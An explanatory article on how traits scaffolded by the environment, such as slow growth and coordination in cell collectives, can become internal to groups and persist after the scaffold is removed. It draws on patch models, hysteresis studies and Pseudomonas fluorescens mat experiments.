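# How scaffolded collective traits become internal, and whether they survive removal of the support

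## What is a scaffolded collective trait, and when does it count as internal?

A scaffolded collective trait is a feature of a group that exists, or that natural selection can act on, only because of a structure outside the group, called the scaffold. Evolutionary biologists and philosophers of biology developed the idea to explain how free-living cells became multicellular organisms. They call the lower-level units, such as cells, particles, and the group they form a collective. Endogenization is the process by which the trait comes to persist without the scaffold. These terms also apply to other groups. A law that fines people who do not pay into a common fund can scaffold cooperation among them, as can a training signal that rewards every AI agent in a team for the team's result. Anyone who studies such a group has to find out whether the trait persists after the scaffold is removed and,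 if so, what now maintains it.

### Reeds in a pond

The usual example is a pond with reeds in it, which the microbiologist Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, retells from his earlier work. Bacteria in the pond use up its oxygen until they can barely grow. There is plenty of oxygen at the surface, but cells can stay there only by holding on to the reeds. A single cell settles on a reed and divides, and its descendants form a mat around the stem. The reeds are far enough apart that the mats never grow into one another. Mats do not float, so each one gets heavier as it grows and eventually sinks. Cells drifting in from another mat can then settle on the bare reed and start a new mat.

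The mats now meet the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: members of a population vary, the variation affects how well they survive and reproduce (their fitness), and offspring resemble their parents. Mats vary because the gaps between reeds keep them separate. They differ in fitness because some last longer than others and seed more reeds. They resemble their parents because each new mat grows from a cell of an old one. Selection therefore acts on two timescales, the doubling time of cells and the much slower birth and death of mats. Cells that grow slowly because they use resources to make glue may be outcompeted inside a mat and still prosper over many generations of mats, since their mats hold together longer.

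*Ecological scaffolding*, a page from Rainey's department at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes simple fragmentation as unlikely to work for long as a way for mats to reproduce. The likelier route depends on cheats, which are mutants that stop making cellulose. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory version in which glass vials stand in for reeds and the mat-forming cells overproduce cellulose. The cheats save resources by not making it, multiply inside the mat and weaken it until it collapses. They can also swim, so they can seed the next mat and thus act as the group's germ line.

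This arrangement comes from the spacing of the reeds, the sinking and the drift between stems, rather than from anything in the cells. A pond without reeds would have no mats to compare.

### The patch model

Rainey, the mathematician Andrew Black and the philosopher of biology Pierrick Bourrat reduced the pond to a mathematical model in 2020, which Bourrat later restated and extended in *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties* (2022). The environment consists of patches, each with a fixed stock of food. A single cell founds each patch and divides, its descendants eat, and the population shrinks when food runs short. Dispersal happens after a fixed interval, T, which spans many cell divisions. The model then draws cells at random from all those still alive, and each founds a fresh patch with a full stock of food. No cell can leave its patch between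 dispersals. The more living cells a patch has at dispersal, the more new patches it tends to found.

Write x for the number of cells in a patch, y for the food left, N for the starting stock and β for the growth rate of the strain. With time counted in average cell lifetimes, the model is

dx/dt = βxy/N − x

dy/dt = −βxy/N

Births slow as the food runs out, while deaths continue at the same rate per cell. The population grows as long as βy/N is above 1, so it peaks when the share of food remaining, y/N, has fallen to 1/β. For a strain with β = 1.8, that is about 56% of the stock. With a stock of a million units, such a strain peaks about 16.5 lifetimes after a single cell founds the patch. A faster strain peaks and crashes sooner.

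Some invented round numbers show what follows. Suppose each patch has food for 64 cells. A fast strain doubles every hour and a slow strain every two hours, and a population that has run out of food halves every hour. The fast founder has 64 descendants at hour 6, when its food is gone, and by hour 12 a single cell survives. The slow founder has only 8 descendants at hour 6 but reaches 64 at hour 12. If the two strains start with equal numbers of patches, dispersal gives these results:

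| Time of dispersal | Living cells per fast patch | Living cells per slow patch | Share of new patches that the slow strain founds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 6 | 64 | 8 | 11% |
| Hour 12 | 1 | 64 | 98% |

Founding by a single cell matters as much as the long interval before dispersal. If one fast and one slow cell found the same patch, the fast strain eats most of the food. When the food runs out, there are between seven and eight fast cells for every slow one, and because both strains then die at the same rate, the ratio stays the same however late dispersal comes. Slow growth is an advantage only when the slow cells keep the food they save, and founding by a single cell ensures that.

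The published simulations behave the same way. They started with 64 patches of cells and ran for 200 rounds of dispersal. The growth rate began at 1.8 and could not exceed 2, and each division had a 2% chance of producing a cell that grew slightly faster or slower. With dispersal every 30 lifetimes, the average growth rate fell and the number of living cells per patch at dispersal rose. With dispersal every 10 lifetimes, the growth rate rose to the maximum of 2. An interval that matched the founding strain's peak would produce no change. When growing time varied randomly between patches, slow growth still evolved, but more gradually and to a less extreme value.

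Slow growth is a modest collective trait, since changes in the cells' growth rates fully account for it. An extension of the model produced a trait that is harder to explain from the standpoint of a single cell. In this version, a dividing cell could sometimes produce a sterile cell, which ate food but could neither divide nor disperse. When sterile cells did nothing for the others, their production fell to zero. When they helped the fertile cells in their patch to disperse, and the interval was long, the chance that a division would produce a sterile cell settled at around 15%. This rudimentary division between body and germ line evolved among cells that had no group life apart from the patches.

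Suppose that the invented strains have just dispersed at hour 12, with 64 slow cells for every fast one, and that cells can now move at any time. A cell that finishes its food can go elsewhere, so growing fast is no longer a disadvantage. Over the next 12 hours each fast cell leaves 4,096 descendants and each slow cell leaves 64, which makes the two strains equally common. After another 12 hours, fast cells outnumber slow ones 64 to 1. Bourrat expects the trait to vanish for the same reason. Once cells can migrate on the timescale of their own divisions, a mutation for faster growth gives them a better chance of invading new patches. He adds that the whole population might then collapse as the fast growers deplete one patch after another.

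This is an inference about what would happen if the patches were removed from the 2020 model, and none of that model's simulations tested it. The reasoning is convincing for a model this simple.

### Pseudo-Darwinian, Darwinian-like and Darwinian

Lewontin's conditions alone cannot pick out the groups that matter. Bourrat borrows an example from the biologist George Williams, who remarked that a herd of fleet deer is also a fleet herd of deer. Herds differ in speed, faster herds lose fewer members to predators, and the herds that descend from them are also fast. All three conditions hold, yet the process consists only of individual deer outrunning individual predators. Any other sets we sorted the deer into would meet the conditions too. Bourrat therefore also asks what produces the variation, fitness differences and heredity at the group level, and he distinguishes three answers.

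| Kind of property | Source of the group's variation, fitness differences and heredity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Darwinian | An observer's choice to group the particles in that way | Fleet deer counted by the herd |
| Darwinian-like | A mechanism in the environment | Mats on separate reeds; cells confined to patches |
| Darwinian | A mechanism inside the group, which gives it some resilience to disturbance | Cells bound together by a matrix that they secrete |

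An environment can create real boundaries between collectives. If grass grows in scattered patches, and deer form herds only because each patch feeds one herd, the boundaries between herds are real, but the grass creates them. Bourrat counts such herds as Darwinian-like at best.

The philosopher Ellen Clarke, whose account Bourrat builds on, leaves open whether the mechanism must become internal. An environmental mechanism might be enough, at least early in a transition, if it is stable enough for its effects to be heritable. Bourrat replies first that an external mechanism may fail to rule out cases like the deer, in which the group does nothing that its members would not do separately. He acknowledges that this has little force against the patch model, where the cells affect one another through the food they share. His second reply is that a small change in the environment could dissolve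 a group that has no internal mechanism, and that an individual ought to be able to withstand some change. His case depends mostly on this second reply, which is partly a decision about what the word "individual" should mean. A biologist who wanted only to predict the next few hundred generations in a pond with permanent reeds could side with Clarke without making worse predictions.

Bourrat's account is the useful one, though, for the question of what lasts after the support is removed. It also makes being internal a matter of degree, since it holds that the wider the range of disturbances a group can withstand, the more of an individual it is. Any trait depends on both the organism and its surroundings, so anyone who calls a trait internal has to specify which change in the surroundings the group can withstand.

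Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues (2024), in *Individuality Through Ecology*, define endogenization as an evolutionary process in which collectives gain the capacity to persist without an ecological scaffold by developing properties that make it unnecessary. Their example is the extracellular matrix, a material that cells secrete around themselves and that can hold them together without a patch or reed. Under this definition, the group must persist after the scaffold is gone, and must do so because of something it has developed. Persistence is easier to show than its cause, and it is easy to confuse evidence for the two. Okasha (2018), in *The strategy of endogenization in evolutionary biology*, uses the same word for a strategy of explanation, borrowed from economics, in which theorists give an evolutionary account of a feature they had earlier taken for granted.

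### The removal test

The direct way to test whether a trait has become internal is to remove the scaffold and follow the trait. Bourrat's 2022 simulation does this and includes the comparisons such a test needs. Some runs never had a scaffold, some kept it throughout, and some lost it after 1,500 cell generations. All ran for up to 30,000 generations. The runs without a scaffold show the value an unsupported trait should return to, and those with a permanent scaffold show the value it starts from. Without both, a measurement taken after removal is hard to interpret, because nobody can tell how far the trait has moved or how far it had to go.

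Whether a trait survives removal of the support also depends on what the experimenter tracks. Opening the walls of the patches immediately ends the separation of the groups, and with it their group-level variation, reproduction and heredity. The slow growth that evolved behind the walls is a property of the cells, and it disappears only as faster-growing cells replace slower ones. A report that "the trait" survived removal may therefore refer to a property of the cells, even though the groups no longer exist.

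The simplest result of removing the support is quick reversion. In the example of the invented strains, the fast strain catches up within 12 hours of the walls opening. The environment had been maintaining the trait, and selection reversed it once the walls opened.

Slow reversion has the same end point but is easier to misread. Under one setting of Bourrat's simulation, the growth rate would have needed more than 30,000 cell generations, the full length of the run, to return to the level of runs that never had a scaffold. The cells had spent only 1,500 generations under the scaffold. If he had stopped the run much sooner, he could easily have counted that setting as a success.

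In other cases the trait stays because the population has reached a second stable state. Bourrat and colleagues imagine a patch with two kinds of food, a poorer one that any cell can eat alone and a richer one that only cells acting together can use. A population of loners cannot switch to the richer food because the half-cooperative types in between do worse than either loners or full cooperators. Biologists picture this as two peaks with a fitness valley between them. The scaffold temporarily removes the loners' peak, and the population climbs the other. When the scaffold is removed, the valley returns, but the population stays on the cooperative peak. Physicists and ecologists call this dependence on history hysteresis. This kind of stability holds against small changes. In Bourrat's simulation, slow growth persisted under some settings, but he notes that cells which somehow jumped to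 a much higher growth rate would still take over. The group is protected because mutation moves in small steps and the intermediate types are too unfit to spread.

The collective can also take over the upkeep of the support. Bourrat and colleagues suggest that waste might pile up around the edge of a food source until it traps the cells feeding there, so that the cells' own activity builds the wall that a reed or a rock pool would otherwise have supplied. Removing the original scaffold would then change little. Whether the wall is internal depends on where one draws the boundary of the group, and they point out that this boundary can shift. The extracellular matrix, for example, lies outside every cell in an animal but is still part of the animal. An experimenter therefore has to say whether she removed the support that started the process or the one that the group now makes for itself.

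Inertia is the most troublesome result because, while it lasts, it looks just like success. Suppose the fast strain has died out in every patch before the walls open. Growth then stays slow only because there are no fast cells for selection to favor. If a faster mutant that can spread appears about once in a thousand generations, an experimenter who watches for a hundred generations has roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing the trait start to disappear. Slow growth throughout those hundred generations fits a group in which the trait has become internal equally well as a group in which no such mutant has appeared yet.

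The difference lies in how the trait responds to pressure, so a test should introduce the kind of variants that mutation would ordinarily produce and track whether they spread. If they die out even with the support removed, something in the group's own makeup or its own surroundings is working against them. If they spread, the trait had persisted only because such variants had not yet arisen. Where nobody can introduce variants, the next best test is a long follow-up, judged against the time an unsupported population takes to change. Persistence for a thousand generations is weak evidence if control populations starting from the same value take ten thousand to change.

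## Under what conditions does a scaffolded trait survive removal of the scaffold?

Two models of ecological scaffolding simulate the removal of the scaffold, and in both the trait survives only under some settings. It survives when selection without the scaffold can maintain a second state that the population could not have reached on its own.

### Growth and dispersal in one genotype

In the original patch model, growth rate was not linked to any other trait, so nothing held back fast growers once cells could move. Bourrat's simulation adds a link by having a single genotype control several traits (pleiotropy). Cells that divide quickly are also likely to leave their patch, while slow dividers tend to stay and make the patch harder for outsiders to enter. Glue could create this link, because making it uses up resources and slows division. It also holds the cell in place and might keep migrants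 out.

The simulation has 200 patches on a grid, each starting with one cell. Each cell has a growth rate between 0 and 2. The starting rates average 1, and a mutation raises or lowers a cell's rate by 1% of the maximum. Each patch can support up to S cells. A population that grows beyond S exhausts the food and dies. The food also spoils after 30 cell generations, which kills any cells still there. Empty patches refill.

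The scaffold is a ban on cells moving between patches, except when the environment changes briefly every T generations. During this change, ordinary division stops and each patch may send out one cell with a growth rate below 0.5 to found a new group in a neighboring patch. In every version of the simulation, this gives slow growers a way to reproduce that fast growers lack.

Bourrat tested 72 combinations of T and S, with T from 3 to 10 and S from 4 to 20 in steps of two. He ran each combination in the three ways described earlier, lifting the temporary scaffold after 1,500 of the 30,000 cell generations. Without the scaffold, the growth rate always climbed to nearly 2. With a permanent scaffold, it fell below 0.3 in most combinations. In a few combinations the whole population died out, because groups with little room and a long wait used up their food before they could send out a founder.

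The outcome after removal depended on both the interval T and the group size S. When T was short enough and S small enough, the growth rate rose a little after the ban ended but stayed below 0.5, the limit for producing founders. With longer intervals or larger groups, it eventually returned toward 2. For groups of up to 12 cells, the return was very slow when the interval was 9 generations and complete when it was 10.

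A cell that mutates to grow slightly faster can no longer found groups at the periodic event once its growth rate passes 0.5. It is only a little better at moving on its own, and its descendants are more likely to exhaust their patch. Frequent founding events make the lost opportunity matter more, and a small S makes exhausting the patch more likely. Together these disadvantages keep the growth rate low. When T is long, founding events are too rare for the lost opportunity to matter much, and when S is large, fast growers have more time to leave before the food runs out.

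At 0.02 per mutation, a lineage would need 75 upward steps to get from 0.5 to 2, and the early steps make it worse off. Bourrat suggests that the group would need policing, meaning some mechanism that removes deviant cells, to protect it against a cell that made the whole jump at once.

Bourrat calls the model preliminary, and there are reasons to agree. His averages exclude populations that collapsed before the end of the 30,000 generations. A slowly rising average could mean either that each population reverts slowly or that populations revert abruptly at different times, and an experiment would need different follow-up in each case. He also writes in the text that large groups take longer to revert, but in a caption that they revert sooner.

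### Why a simple trait follows the size of the patch

*Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs, Bourrat and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general treatment. Its model also has cells living on patches, and each patch starts with R units of food. Each time a cell eats a unit, it divides with probability p. Otherwise it leaves as a propagule, a cell that can found a new group elsewhere. When the food is gone, any cells still in the patch die and the patch refills. A propagule settles if it finds an empty patch and dies if it doesn't.

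Suppose first that each cell inherits a fixed value of p, written θ. If θ is 0, the founder leaves at once, so each group produces one propagule and the population cannot grow. If θ is 1, the cells divide until the food is gone and then all die without leaving any propagules. The best value lies in between and rises with R, because a larger stock of food makes it worthwhile to build a larger group before sending cells away.

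Each patch size has one value of θ at which evolution stops. Mutants with slightly different values cannot displace it, and populations that start elsewhere evolve toward it. If the experimenter makes the patches smaller, θ falls to the stable value for the new size, and if she restores the old size, θ rises again. The trait responds to scaffolding, but the change does not persist after the scaffold is removed, however long the scaffold lasted.

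### A trait with two stable values

The trait behaves differently if cells can detect whether they have company. With n as the number of cells in the patch, the new rule is

p(θ, n) = θ if n = 1

p(θ, n) = 1 − θ if n > 1

At θ = 0.5, a cell behaves the same way alone as it does with other cells. At θ = 1, which Doulcier and colleagues call perfect coordination, a cell always divides when alone and always leaves when other cells are present. At θ = 0 it does the opposite, so every founder leaves at once.

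Perfect coordination produces R/2 propagules from a patch with R units of food. The founder eats one unit and divides, then one of the two cells eats a unit and leaves, and the remaining cell repeats the cycle. A patch of 20 units therefore produces 10 propagules, and a patch of 100 produces 50. Every cell that leaves, except the founder, must first be born, so departures can exceed divisions by at most one, and no strategy can do better when R is even.

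Doulcier and colleagues plot propagule production against θ for patches of different sizes. Their rules are simple enough to work out the expected numbers directly:

| Value of θ | Propagules from a patch with 20 units | Propagules from a patch with 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 2.6 | 8.6 |
| 0.50 | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| 0.66 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 50 |

In the small patches, each step toward coordination increases propagule production, so selection carries the population to θ = 1. In the large patches, production falls from 8.6 to 5.0 near θ = 0.66, the bottom of the fitness valley, before it rises to 50. A population that starts at θ = 0.5 therefore moves down to about 0.41 and stays there, although coordinated cells would produce almost six times as many propagules.

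The valley exists because cells can use a large patch in two different ways. At θ = 0.41, most founders leave immediately, but those that divide tend to keep dividing, because cells in a group now divide more often than they leave. About one founder in six starts a group that grows until all 100 units are gone, sending out about 38 propagules on the way. At θ = 0.66, cells in a group usually leave, so groups stay small. A cell left alone still leaves about a third of the time, which ends the group. On average, these groups eat only about nine units before the patch is empty of cells, and the other 91 go to waste. Staying small works well only when lone cells almost never leave.

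Smaller patches remove the advantage of growing large. With 20 units, a group that grows until the food is gone sends out only six or seven propagules, too few to make up for all the founders that left at once. In the model, coordination is the only stable outcome below a threshold of 39 units, and there are two stable outcomes above it.

### The three conditions

From this picture Doulcier and colleagues derive three conditions that a scaffolded trait must meet to become endogenized:

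1. Without the scaffold, both the original trait value and the collective one are evolutionarily stable.
2. With the scaffold, the original value is unstable, so that selection moves the population away from it.
3. By the time the scaffold is removed, the population has moved far enough that selection in the original environment will carry it on to the collective value, and not back to the old one.

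The fixed probability of dividing fails the requirement of two stable values because each patch size has only one. The rule that depends on company meets all three requirements, provided the small patches last long enough. This is the hysteresis described earlier.

Doulcier and colleagues simulated cells that started at θ = 0.5 in patches of 100 units and settled near 0.41. They then reduced the patches to 20 units for a set time before restoring them. The average trait value returned to about 0.41 if they restored the patches early, but rose to 1 and stayed there if they waited until the population had passed the valley. For intermediate durations, some runs ended at each value, because the mutations that selection works on arise at random times.

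When a trait disappears after an experimenter removes the scaffold, there are two possible explanations. The population may not have had time to cross the valley, in which case a longer period under the scaffold should work. Or there may be no valley, in which case no amount of time will help. Doulcier and colleagues suggest telling these apart by trying many different population structures and looking for an abrupt change in how the trait responds. Keeping the scaffold in place longer can't replace this test, because a trait with one stable value reverts after a thousand generations of support just as it does after ten.

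Coordination in large patches is also more secure than slow growth in Bourrat's simulation. No mutant could displace coordinated cells, however large its mutation, because nothing on the other side of the valley produces more than about nine propagules. By the same reasoning, a cell that jumped straight from 0.41 to 1 could spread in large patches without a scaffold. The scaffold is necessary in this model only because mutations are small. Whether a real population needs one depends on whether its mutations can produce coordination all at once, as a mutation in a single regulatory gene conceivably might.

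### A gradient of patches in place of a temporary scaffold

Nobody needs to impose a scaffold and then remove it if conditions vary from place to place. Doulcier and colleagues simulated 980 patches arranged by size, from 100 units of food down to 2, and let propagules move only between patches of the same or neighboring sizes. One caption gives the range as 50 to 0, but either range crosses the threshold of 39, which is what matters.

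Cells with θ = 0.5 started in the richest patches and soon spread to every patch that could support them, although the poorest were usually empty because their populations were too small to last. The trait settled toward 0.41 in patches above the threshold, while coordination evolved in patches below it. Coordinated cells then moved back up the gradient into the rich patches and outcompeted the original type there.

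The authors call the middle part of the gradient a Goldilocks zone because patches there are small enough to favor coordination but large enough to support a population. Coordination can evolve only in this zone, but once evolved it can persist well outside it. They conjecture that such zones, even if rare, could start evolutionary transitions, and they suggest the mineral pores of hydrothermal vents as a possible example for the first cells.

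*Biological arrow of time* (2024) reports an objection from Watson and colleagues that ecological scaffolding has to assume "fortuitous extrinsic conditions". In their view, the theory solves the chicken-and-egg problem of collective evolution by letting the environment temporarily stand in for one of the two things that each depend on the other. The gradient weakens this objection, because suitable conditions need to occur in only a few places if what evolves there can spread. It does not explain why a suitable place should exist, and the gradient in the simulation contains one by design.

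The gradient is also weaker evidence than the temporary scaffold that coordination survives without support. The small patches remain until the end of the run and can keep sending coordinated cells into the large ones. Showing that the large patches no longer need the small ones would require cutting the small ones off after coordination had spread. The simulations with a temporary scaffold in effect do this, since every patch returns to 100 units at the same time.

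### What the modelers removed

Doulcier and colleagues contrast their procedure with earlier work, including Bourrat's, in which lifting the scaffold meant removing all the structure the environment imposed on the population. They keep that structure throughout and reset one of its parameters, the amount of food per patch, to its earlier value. For them, removal means returning to conditions in which the trait would not have evolved.

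Bourrat's simulation removes the ban on movement but keeps the 200 patches, the limits on their food and the founding event every T generations. According to his explanation, slow growth persists because the founding event gives slow cells a way to reproduce. He did not simulate stopping that event as well, but slow growers would then lose the advantage that keeps them in the population, and the growth rate would presumably climb back to 2.

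Perfectly coordinated cells keep their behavior in large patches, but the patches still create the boundaries between groups and ensure that a single cell founds each group. In Bourrat's terms, the groups remain Darwinian-like even though one of their traits has become stable. In his own model, sticky cells supply part of the boundary themselves by helping to keep outsiders off their patch.

Another limitation is that a perfectly coordinated group never has more than two cells at a time. Doulcier and colleagues attribute this to simplifications in the model. Cells sense one another perfectly, respond without delay, and never die while food lasts, so larger groups have no advantage. When the researchers relaxed these assumptions, groups reached an average maximum of about four cells. They also report that the hysteresis tends to disappear when the number of cells becomes large, which is a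 serious gap in a theory meant to explain the origin of organisms with many cells. This loss may only reflect the trait they chose, but the paper does not show hysteresis in any large group.

They also ignore migration into patches that already contain cells, so each group descends from one founder, a condition the original patch model relied on heavily. If outsiders could enter, an uncoordinated lineage might exploit the food that a coordinated group was using slowly. With unlimited mixing the patches would cease to matter, and the authors expect that even limited mixing could make both scaffolding and endogenization harder. Bourrat allows some entry into occupied patches but makes it difficult when the residents are sticky.

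Bourrat and colleagues hold that endogenization succeeds only if the collective also suppresses conflict among its members. Neither simulation models the evolution of a mechanism for doing this. That omission matters less for coordinated cells in large patches, where a mutant gains nothing by deviating, than for the slow growers in Bourrat's simulation.

### How secure a second stable state is

A population with two stable states will not necessarily stay in one of them. Piszkin and Vural (2025), in *Evolutionary Hysteresis*, studied this in a general model of evolution without groups. The model has two genes with two variants each, and mismatched combinations are less fit than matching ones. When they slowly raised and lowered the strength of selection, the population lagged behind and traced a loop, because it could not easily pass through the mismatched combinations.

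Chance can still carry a population across such a barrier, at a rate that falls exponentially with population size. A trait that survives removal of its scaffold in a population of millions might therefore be lost by chance in a small one, even with the same landscape. Moderate random variation in selection also helped populations cross the barrier, which weakened the effect of history. In the two scaffolding models, the environment stays the same after removal, apart from Bourrat's regular founding event, so the models may overstate how long a trait would last in a pond or a gut where conditions vary daily.

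Loops can also appear when there is only one stable state. If the environment changes faster than the population can adapt, the population's trait lags behind, and a graph of the trait against the environment shows a loop that closely resembles true hysteresis. Piszkin and Vural found such loops in their model even when they removed the penalty for mixed combinations. Holding the environment constant distinguishes the two cases, because a lagging population will catch up, while one in a second stable state will stay there.

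This limits what their field data can show about scaffolds. They analyzed 20 years of DNA samples from a bacterium in Lake Mendota, Wisconsin, and found significant loops in about 65% of the gene variants that rose and fell with the seasons. They present this as the first direct empirical evidence of evolutionary hysteresis. But the lake's temperature never stops cycling, so a simple lag could also produce these loops. The bacteria are also not known to form collectives there. The finding makes history-dependence in natural populations more plausible, but it does not show that a population has stayed in a new state after a temporary change in its environment.

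### Altruism without a second stable state

*The role of the ecological scaffold* (Jones, Meynell and colleagues, 2023) models a trait that spreads under a scaffold but that nothing maintains once the scaffold is removed. Altruistic microbes release a substance that lowers the death rate of every cell in their group, including their own, but they take up food 2% more slowly than selfish cells and so divide more slowly. Selection within any group always favors the selfish type.

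The scaffold has three parts: separate groups, occasional mixing between them, and a severe shortage of food. The shortage works mainly by making groups small. In small groups, chance has a large influence on which type survives, an effect known as genetic drift, and a slight disadvantage matters little. Altruistic groups are also about six times as large as selfish ones, because fewer of their cells die, and so they send out more migrants. The simulations compared two rates of food supply, with these results for migrations in which a quarter of one group moves into another:

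| Event | Chance with 5 units of food per generation | Chance with 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| One altruistic mutant takes over a selfish group | 4.4% | 0.004% |
| One selfish mutant takes over an altruistic group | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Migrants from an altruistic group take over a selfish one | 52% | 3% |
| Migrants from a selfish group take over an altruistic one | 7% | 50% |

When food was scarce, altruism could spread from a population that was entirely selfish at the start, but it needed both scarcity and mixing between groups to take over. With 49 groups and random migration every 100 generations, altruists made up more than 95% of the cells after 20,000 generations in 28 of 100 runs. This rose to 58 of 100 runs when the simulation instead pooled all the cells every 100 generations and divided them into new groups. Without any mixing, a run of a million generations settled at about 14 altruistic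 groups out of 49. When food was plentiful, a single altruistic group placed among selfish ones always died out under either kind of mixing.

Jones and colleagues conclude that a population of altruists remains vulnerable to any change that removes part of the scaffold. A sharp increase in the food supply, for example, would let selfish mutants return and displace them. This is an inference, because none of their simulations starts with altruists everywhere and then removes the scaffold, but the table strongly supports it. When food is plentiful, selfish migrants have an even chance of taking over an altruistic group, while altruistic migrants almost never take over a selfish one.

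The decline might still take a while to begin. With plentiful food, an altruistic group has about 1,000 cells, and in the model each cell has a one-in-a-million chance per generation of mutating to the selfish type. If 1.6% of those mutants take over their group, one of the 49 groups turns selfish about every 1,300 generations on average. An observer who stopped after 200 generations would most likely find every group still altruistic, but only because no selfish mutant had taken over yet.

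Jones and colleagues suggest that altruists might come to need the scaffold less if the disadvantage of altruism gradually shrank. A more efficient way of producing or using the shared substance helps an altruist even among other altruists. In their model, cutting the disadvantage from 2% to 0.2% made it possible for altruism to take over with ten times as much food. They find this route more promising than a mechanism by which altruists find and join one another, which they think is unlikely to evolve once altruism is universal because there are no selfish cells left to avoid.

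Jones and colleagues imagine that the food supply might alternate slowly between scarcity and plenty, so that altruism repeatedly spreads and disappears. Lineages whose altruism reduced their fitness slightly less would last longer in times of plenty, and over many cycles some might reduce this loss enough to survive those times altogether. The population would need the support to come and go many times, whereas one long enough period under the scaffold can be sufficient on the route through a fitness valley. Jones and colleagues have not yet simulated whether this would work.

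## Can bacteria make an imposed life cycle their own?

Experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* are the closest laboratory equivalent to the pond with reeds. Researchers imposed a life cycle on mats of these bacteria, and some lines evolved a genetic switch that carries out the central step of the cycle. The researchers still supply the rest, including the timing and the transfers between vials.

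### Body and seed

As in the pond, bacteria in a vial of unshaken broth soon run short of oxygen except near the surface. Biologists call the original cells smooth cells and certain mutants wrinkly spreaders, after the look of their colonies on an agar plate. Wrinkly spreaders overproduce cellulose, stay stuck together after they divide and build a mat across the surface. The mat gives them access to oxygen, so they grow faster than the cells below, as Spiers explains in *A Mechanistic Explanation Linking Adaptive Mutation, Niche Change, and Fitness Advantage* (2014). According to the Max Planck Society's *Evolution fuels diversity*, smooth cells colonize the surface first and change conditions there in ways that help the mutants establish themselves.

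Cells make cellulose when they contain a lot of a signaling molecule called cyclic-di-GMP. The genome has 39 genes for enzymes that might make this molecule, yet 26 independently evolved mat formers all had mutations in three pathways, according to *Experimental evolution reveals hidden diversity in evolutionary pathways*. Most of these mutations broke a gene that normally inhibits one of the enzymes. A further mutation can stop cellulose production and turn a mat former back into a smooth cell.

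Smooth cells that arise inside a mat are cheats that eventually make it collapse. Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, tested whether these cheats could serve as seeds. Many biologists have instead assumed that groups of cells had to suppress cheats before they could become organisms. Like a body without eggs or sperm, a mat without smooth cells can thrive for a while but leaves no offspring. An animal's germ cells and body cells have the same genes and use them differently, but the bacteria at first needed a new mutation for every change from body to seed and back.

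### An imposed life cycle

Each generation of the imposed cycle took nine days of growth, and the researchers ran it as follows:

1. A single mat-forming colony founded a vial and grew undisturbed for six days.
2. If the mat was still intact, the researchers broke it up, spread a sample on agar and looked for smooth colonies. They pooled the smooth cells and moved some to a fresh vial.
3. After three days, they spread a sample again and picked one colony of the most common mat-forming type to found the next mat.

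A line of descent died out if its mat collapsed, if the mat produced no smooth cells, or if those cells produced no new mat formers. In a first trial, all 120 lines had died out by the sixth generation, mostly because smooth cells did not appear in time.

The main experiment added lineage selection, in which whole lines of descent competed to persist. The researchers divided 120 lines into 15 sets of eight. Whenever a line died, they replaced it with a copy of a random survivor from the same set. They replaced about five lines per set each generation. Each survivor was equally likely to be copied, so a line could leave more descendants only by completing the cycle more reliably than the others.

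After ten generations, the evolved lines left more offspring mats than newly made mat formers did when each competed against the same marked strain, but their mats contained fewer cells. Hammerschmidt and colleagues call this fitness decoupling, since the lines did better while the cells did worse. They measured cell fitness as the total number of cells in a mat, not how well a cell competes with its neighbors, so the claim about cells is weaker than the claim about lines. Faster growth does not explain the improvement, since the smooth cells grew no faster than before. Instead, the evolved lines became better at switching, producing the cell type needed for the next phase earlier and more reliably. This ability peaked on the sixth day even when the researchers extended the phases, which suggests that selection had adjusted the cells to the experimenters' schedule.

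In the control treatment, the researchers founded both phases with mat formers and discarded the smooth cells, but still used single colonies as founders and replaced dead lines. After ten generations these lines also left more offspring mats, but their mats contained more cells, which was enough to explain the gain. Smooth cells appeared in fewer of the evolved mats than of the original ones, and they appeared later. Replacing dead lines was therefore not enough to produce a switch, and lines improved at switching only when their survival depended on it.

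### The switch in line 17

The fittest line, number 17, had 53 mutations by its eleventh generation, although it had switched between mat-forming and smooth cells only 21 times since the ancestor. The extra mutations came from a one-letter DNA change in *mutS*, a gene that helps repair copying errors. The researchers traced many of the later switches to *wspR*, a gene for one of the enzymes that make cyclic-di-GMP.

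The *wspR* gene contains a run of seven guanines, the DNA letter G. The copying machinery tends to slip on such runs and add or drop a letter, and the damaged *mutS* left more of these slips uncorrected. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so an eighth G garbles everything after it, which disables the enzyme the gene encodes and makes the cell smooth. When a later slip removes the extra G, the enzyme works again and the cell's descendants form a mat. Earlier mutations had made this switching possible by keeping the enzyme active whenever the gene was intact and by closing off other routes to mat formation.

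To test the role of *mutS*, the researchers restored the gene to its original form in line 17. On a 24-hour cycle, the restored lines died before completing one generation, while lines with the mutation survived. On a 48-hour cycle, the restored lines could switch, but less reliably, and with one exception they did not use the run of guanines. Other mutations had thus given line 17 some ability to switch, and the broken repair gene made switching fast and dependable.

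The switch arose in only one of the 15 sets, where it spread to all eight lines. We can't reliably estimate how often such switches evolve from a single origin, but it shows that the ability to alternate, which at first depended on lucky mutations, can become a heritable property of the cells.

### Mixing the seeds

The lines in this experiment never exchanged cells, but seeds in a pond would usually meet seeds from other mats. Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2020) allowed this mixing in a second treatment, reported in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*. They ran it alongside the first, with the same 15 sets of eight lines and ten generations. The mixed treatment differed only after the six-day phase, when they pooled the smooth cells from all the surviving mats in a set and used the mixture to start all eight vials of the three-day phase.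 Each new mat still began from a single colony.

Without mixing, the lines became better at leaving offspring mats, and the number of cells per mat fell. With mixing, that number rose, and the ability to leave offspring mats did not change significantly. Switching became slightly more reliable in the mixed lines, but the gain was far smaller than in the unmixed lines.

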